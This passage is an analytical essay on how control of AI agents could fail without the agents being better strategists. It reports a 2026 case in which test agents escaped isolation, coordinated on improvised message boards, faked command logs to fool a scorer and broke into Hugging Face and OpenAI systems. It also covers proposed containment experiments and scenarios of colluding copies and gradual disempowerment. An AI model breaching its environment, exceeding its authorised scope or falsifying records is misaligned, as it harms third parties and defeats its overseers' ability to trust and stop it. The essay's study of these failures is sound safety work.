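Research also tests whether agents can decide what is worth doing. For the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their essay on the case studies *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

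"Yet" is the right word, because the evidence comes from only two projects and companies have released stronger models since. The judges had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have been hard to please. Still, it is some evidence that an agent can be much better at carrying out a plan than at choosing one. This is partly reassuring for overseers, because an agent with poor judgement about what matters is unlikely to devise a brilliant long-term deception. But the payments agent doesn't need to choose its own goal if its training has already given it a bad one.

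These results show that AI systems match expert forecasters, are better than unaided experts at persuading strangers by text, and are increasingly able to finish long tasks. None of them compares an autonomous AI system with an institution whose staff have equally good AI, so they are equally weak evidence for AI's strategic superiority and for the view that overseers with AI will keep up.

### An experiment that would decide it

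The easiest useful step would be to add a third team to Metaculus's contest, made up of Pros who see the bots' forecasts before giving their own. If this team beat the bots, people would still be contributing something. If it only matched them, people would be superfluous, as they are in chess, and if it did worse, people would be making the forecasts less accurate. Good Judgment has called for a live contest with questions from real decision makers, continual updating and a public record of who was most accurate. That format would suit this comparison well.

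Forecasters don't have to deal with an opponent who reacts to their forecasts, though, so the main experiment would need a longer and more hostile contest. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses a suitable game. Freeciv is a clone of *Civilization*, in which players build up rival countries over thousands of years of history. The institute chose it to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They could use it to study strategy in this way:

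1. Give one country to an autonomous AI system and another to a team of five people who can use the same model, with the same budget for computing.
2. Let the players negotiate with each other and with other countries by text, so that persuasion, concealment and alliances count as well as planning.
3. Run each game over several weeks, with a clock that doesn't stop while people read, sleep or argue.
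4. Replay each game from the same starting position with the sides swapped, so that neither benefits from a better map.

The experiment could be small, because a strategically superior system would win reliably and researchers wouldn't need to detect a slight lead. If the two sides were evenly matched, the AI system would win 15 or more of 20 independent games only about 2% of the time. If its true chance of winning each game were 95%, it would almost always win at least 15. Distinguishing a 55% chance from an even one would take about 400 games, but a system with a 55% chance couldn't reliably defeat an overseer.

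A fair game would still leave out the overseers' authority, so the second half of the experiment should deliberately favour them. The AI system would run payments for a simulated firm for three months and score points for every dollar it moved to a forbidden account. A human team would have the ordinary controls: spending limits, logs, audits and the right to freeze the account. The researchers would vary only the team's AI. Some teams would have none, some a model a year older than the agent's, some the same model, and some an equally good model from another company. Comparing the last two groups would show whether copies of the agent tend to overlook what the agent does.

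This design tests the dependence claim by measuring how large a lead AI agents can have before ordinary controls fail. If teams with year-old models kept losses small, ordinary controls could still work when overseers were somewhat behind. Equal access would offer little protection if even teams with the same model lost heavily.

One weakness of the experiment is that an agent might play badly on purpose if it worked out what the results were for, although researchers could make this less likely by training it to win. Another is that five people with a simulated bank have much less support than a real firm, which has real banks, courts and police behind it. A heavy defeat for the human team would therefore show only that some overseers can lose. A clear win for the team would be more informative, because real overseers have more help available, provided they use it.

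The two halves also need different standards of success. In the game, winning half the time would mean that people with AI were keeping up. In the payments test, stopping half the agent's thefts would mean that the team watching it was as good a strategist as the agent, but the firm would still go bankrupt.

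## Whether control can fail without superiority

That bankrupt firm's agent would have been no better at strategy than its staff. Control would have failed even though the premise that AI agents never out-strategise us was true. The best-documented case of AI agents escaping control, in July 2026, looks much like this.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended each agent to work alone, without the internet. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed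 with one another came from those 198.

They discussed them on a message board they had improvised inside a service meant for installing software. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

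Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal answers. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's own account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The attack was unnecessary in either case, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check the transcripts for cheating.

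OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of these dates.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know what it meant |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
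| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded the software service and it crashed | OpenAI blocked the known routes, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and shut them out |
| 19–20 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

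Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police, but it could not say whose agents had broken in.

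OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its own agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Identifying the source had taken nine days from the start of the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day. By then it had stopped the test, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and begun rebuilding the systems they had taken over. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

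Congress moved quickly at first. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of the House unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report incidents and build a way to shut down their systems. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by a careers charity that campaigns on AI risk, lists what had followed by mid-September: an oversight letter with 23 questions, a complaint that OpenAI's reply was "insufficient", a Senate investigation, a bill to ban superintelligence, and a non-binding pledge by more than 100 companies.

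Outsiders know more about what the agents did than about why OpenAI's controls failed. Wijk and colleagues saw about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards and repairs or the later takeover of its own systems. The public has only OpenAI's account of these matters, though much of what the company has admitted is unflattering.

### Carelessness or weak controls?

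The failure can be explained without assuming that these agents were better strategists than OpenAI. They spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions recorded by Hugging Face failed. The agents also got in one another's way, and one complained on the board that others were blocking its queue and ignoring its requests to pause. They stored their messages on OpenAI's computers, where staff could have read them. They still broke into another company's live systems, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. On this reading, the controls failed against agents that a competent overseer should have stopped.

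Other people blame OpenAI and think the rest of the system worked. The law professor Klonick writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She wants incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and liability for harm to third parties. She also notes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover models a company uses only internally. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. One researcher told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have completely cut the test off from the outside world.

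Klonick wrote before the August reports, which support her only in part. The agents set up their first message board in May with access that OpenAI had given them, so nothing was blocking them. Later they got past several barriers that looked secure, using flaws that nobody had known about. A test environment with no outside connections would have stopped them in both cases.

The two readings describe different stages of the same event, so both can be right. Prevention failed, but detection and repair worked, if detection by the victim counts. The agents were governable, since people stopped them before they did anything irreversible, but only just, and partly by luck. The victim, Hugging Face, is an AI company that uses AI to monitor its systems, and a hospital might have taken much longer to notice.

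### What to expect from a more capable model

If carelessness was the cause, a more capable model should stay contained as long as its developer isolates and monitors it properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) offers some support. It compares the breach with incidents that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported soon afterwards, and finds the same three conditions each time: somebody had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. Anthropic found its agents intruding on real companies in only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. But the comparison covers only tests that went wrong. To show that the three conditions were to blame, researchers would also need to know how often they were present when nothing happened.

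On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on the 7th, and on the 8th the agents found new routes. Closing known holes one by one had worked for about a day. On 20 July, OpenAI instead blocked all outgoing network access from that research environment. Such external limits on power are appealing because they don't require anyone to guess what an agent will try next.

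The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a more relaxed view of failures of this kind, but its argument is hard to reconcile with Khlaaf's. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the phrase "normal accident" for failures that complex systems produce even under flawless management. If the breach was one of those, better engineering will make such accidents rarer without ending them, and much depends on how well people respond. The think tank's precedent is the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about 10% of the internet in 1988. The American government responded by creating a permanent emergency response team, which started with four part-time workers. Building a proper international network of such teams then took until about 2005. The think tank doubts that there will be that much time for AI agents.

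A more capable model would also probably be harder to catch, because failed attempts set off alarms and a better hacker fails less often. Some agents had learned to fake the record of their own commands, and at least 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained fakes. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation under the same title, says these cases were all obvious tests and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The fakes were meant to fool the scorer, but an agent could use the same technique to fool an auditor.

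The three auditors had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, they noticed no case of the model misleading them but could not rule it out.

OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, about seven still would. A single agent set up the main message board in July, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours, so seven might be enough to recruit the rest. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This also suggests that the underlying tendency remained after the repairs.

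### Several hundred million copies

The breach involved 1,200 agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered a far larger number in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets superintelligence aside and supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as people. He estimates that whoever built the first such system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly the combined workforce of the United States and the European Union.

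The estimate depends on training a model taking vastly more computation than running it. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy working at human speed needs 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies for a year. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, it could run only about 3 million for a year. Nobody knows these quantities to within a factor of 100, which matters because 3 million workers is a very large company, while 317 million is closer to a civilisation.

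Karnofsky also assumes that the copies want to disempower people and will work together to do it. He is asking whether they could, and addresses whether they would elsewhere. He doesn't think it would help much if many companies and governments had their own AI systems, because those systems might side with one another against all their owners. He also doesn't think that having no bodies would stop the copies, because they could earn money, recruit human allies and obtain computers in places that people couldn't easily reach.

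An overseer who considers only one agent at a time would miss the danger posed by their numbers. Suppose a million human inspectors were watching 317 million copies of an agent. Each inspector would have 317 agents to follow, all working round the clock. Even agents that were quite poor at concealment could get away with a lot. The inspectors would need AI systems to do most of the watching, and would then depend on those systems not colluding with the agents.

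Testing one copy may not reveal what a thousand will do, either. During the breach, one agent noted in its written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its task and that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and it paused. A developer who had tested that agent alone might have recorded a success. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents.

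Such a population might work together well. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached separately, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. According to Platformer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worries that AI systems are better at coordinating than people and much faster. But the agents Wijk and colleagues studied had a crude weakness, which was that they stopped when their runs ended. Early on 12 July this happened to most of them at once, including the coordinators, and activity on the board fell away soon afterwards. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended together. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and Karnofsky's copies would also run on someone's computers at first.

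Whether Karnofsky's scenario shows control failing without superiority depends on whether the opponent is each copy or the whole population. No single copy out-strategises anyone, but the population might well be strategically superior to its overseers, in which case the dependence claim already covers the scenario. However, the larger side can also win without better strategy, as a large army under a mediocre general often beats a small one under a good general. So anyone who relies on the premise that AI agents won't out-strategise us has to apply it to populations of agents, and add a second premise about how many there are and who can switch them off.

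### Losing influence without a contest

In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could also lose control without any attack or deception. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI systems become a cheaper substitute in nearly all of these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people's interests.

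Strikes show how control could fail without AI superiority. If people do 90% of a country's work, a one-week general strike costs it about 1.7% of a year's output, and a government will try hard to avoid that. If people do 5% of the work, the same strike costs about 0.1%. The workers have the same right to strike as before, and no AI system has outwitted them, but the government can now wait out the strike. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content than one funded by taxes on their wages. Political scientists have long suspected something similar of states funded by oil.

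Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment can affect what voters ask for. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it. The firm whose agent pays its suppliers could pass every audit along the way, because the agent would be doing what the firm had told it to. Permissions and logs keep an agent answerable to its owner, but they don't make the owner answerable to anyone else.

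For control to fail this way, AI systems would have to be capable enough to replace people almost everywhere, which means being at least as good as most people at most jobs. They wouldn't have to be hostile or able to beat a determined overseer.

### Can people still change the rules?

Voters could presumably stop this. A parliament can tax AI companies, share out the money and reserve certain decisions for people, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work and could hardly threaten a strike, yet governments in most rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Shareholders can also tell a company to keep people in charge.

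Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues answer that people would also be losing the means to change the rules. They would have to recognise the problem through media and advisers that were increasingly AI, and act through governments that needed them less and less. Whoever acted first would be at a competitive disadvantage. A company that kept expensive human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that held AI back might fall behind its rivals. The early stages would also bring cheaper goods and better services, so there might be little demand for change while it was still easy.

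This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a legal right to change the rules is enough. The pensioners don't fully refute it, because they live among millions of workers who expect to grow old themselves, and in states whose police and soldiers have parents. Nobody has seen how pensioners would fare in a society made up entirely of pensioners. But the answer shows only that people could gradually lose their influence, not that they would lose it before using it. The paper relies mostly on reasoning and historical analogy, and doesn't measure how fast influence is shifting or how far it could shift before voters lost the power to reverse it. The pace matters a great deal, because a parliament that acted early could write protections that would be hard to remove later.

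Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable. They want researchers to measure how much influence people still have in each area, and governments to limit how much AI systems can have. Those would be ordinary measures, as would cutting a hacking test off from the network or limiting how many copies of an agent one company may run. The breach and these arguments show that control can fail even when AI systems are no better at strategy than their overseers, but they don't show that ordinary governance is hopeless. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced the alert to the agents, and the company could have disconnected its test that day without out-thinking them.
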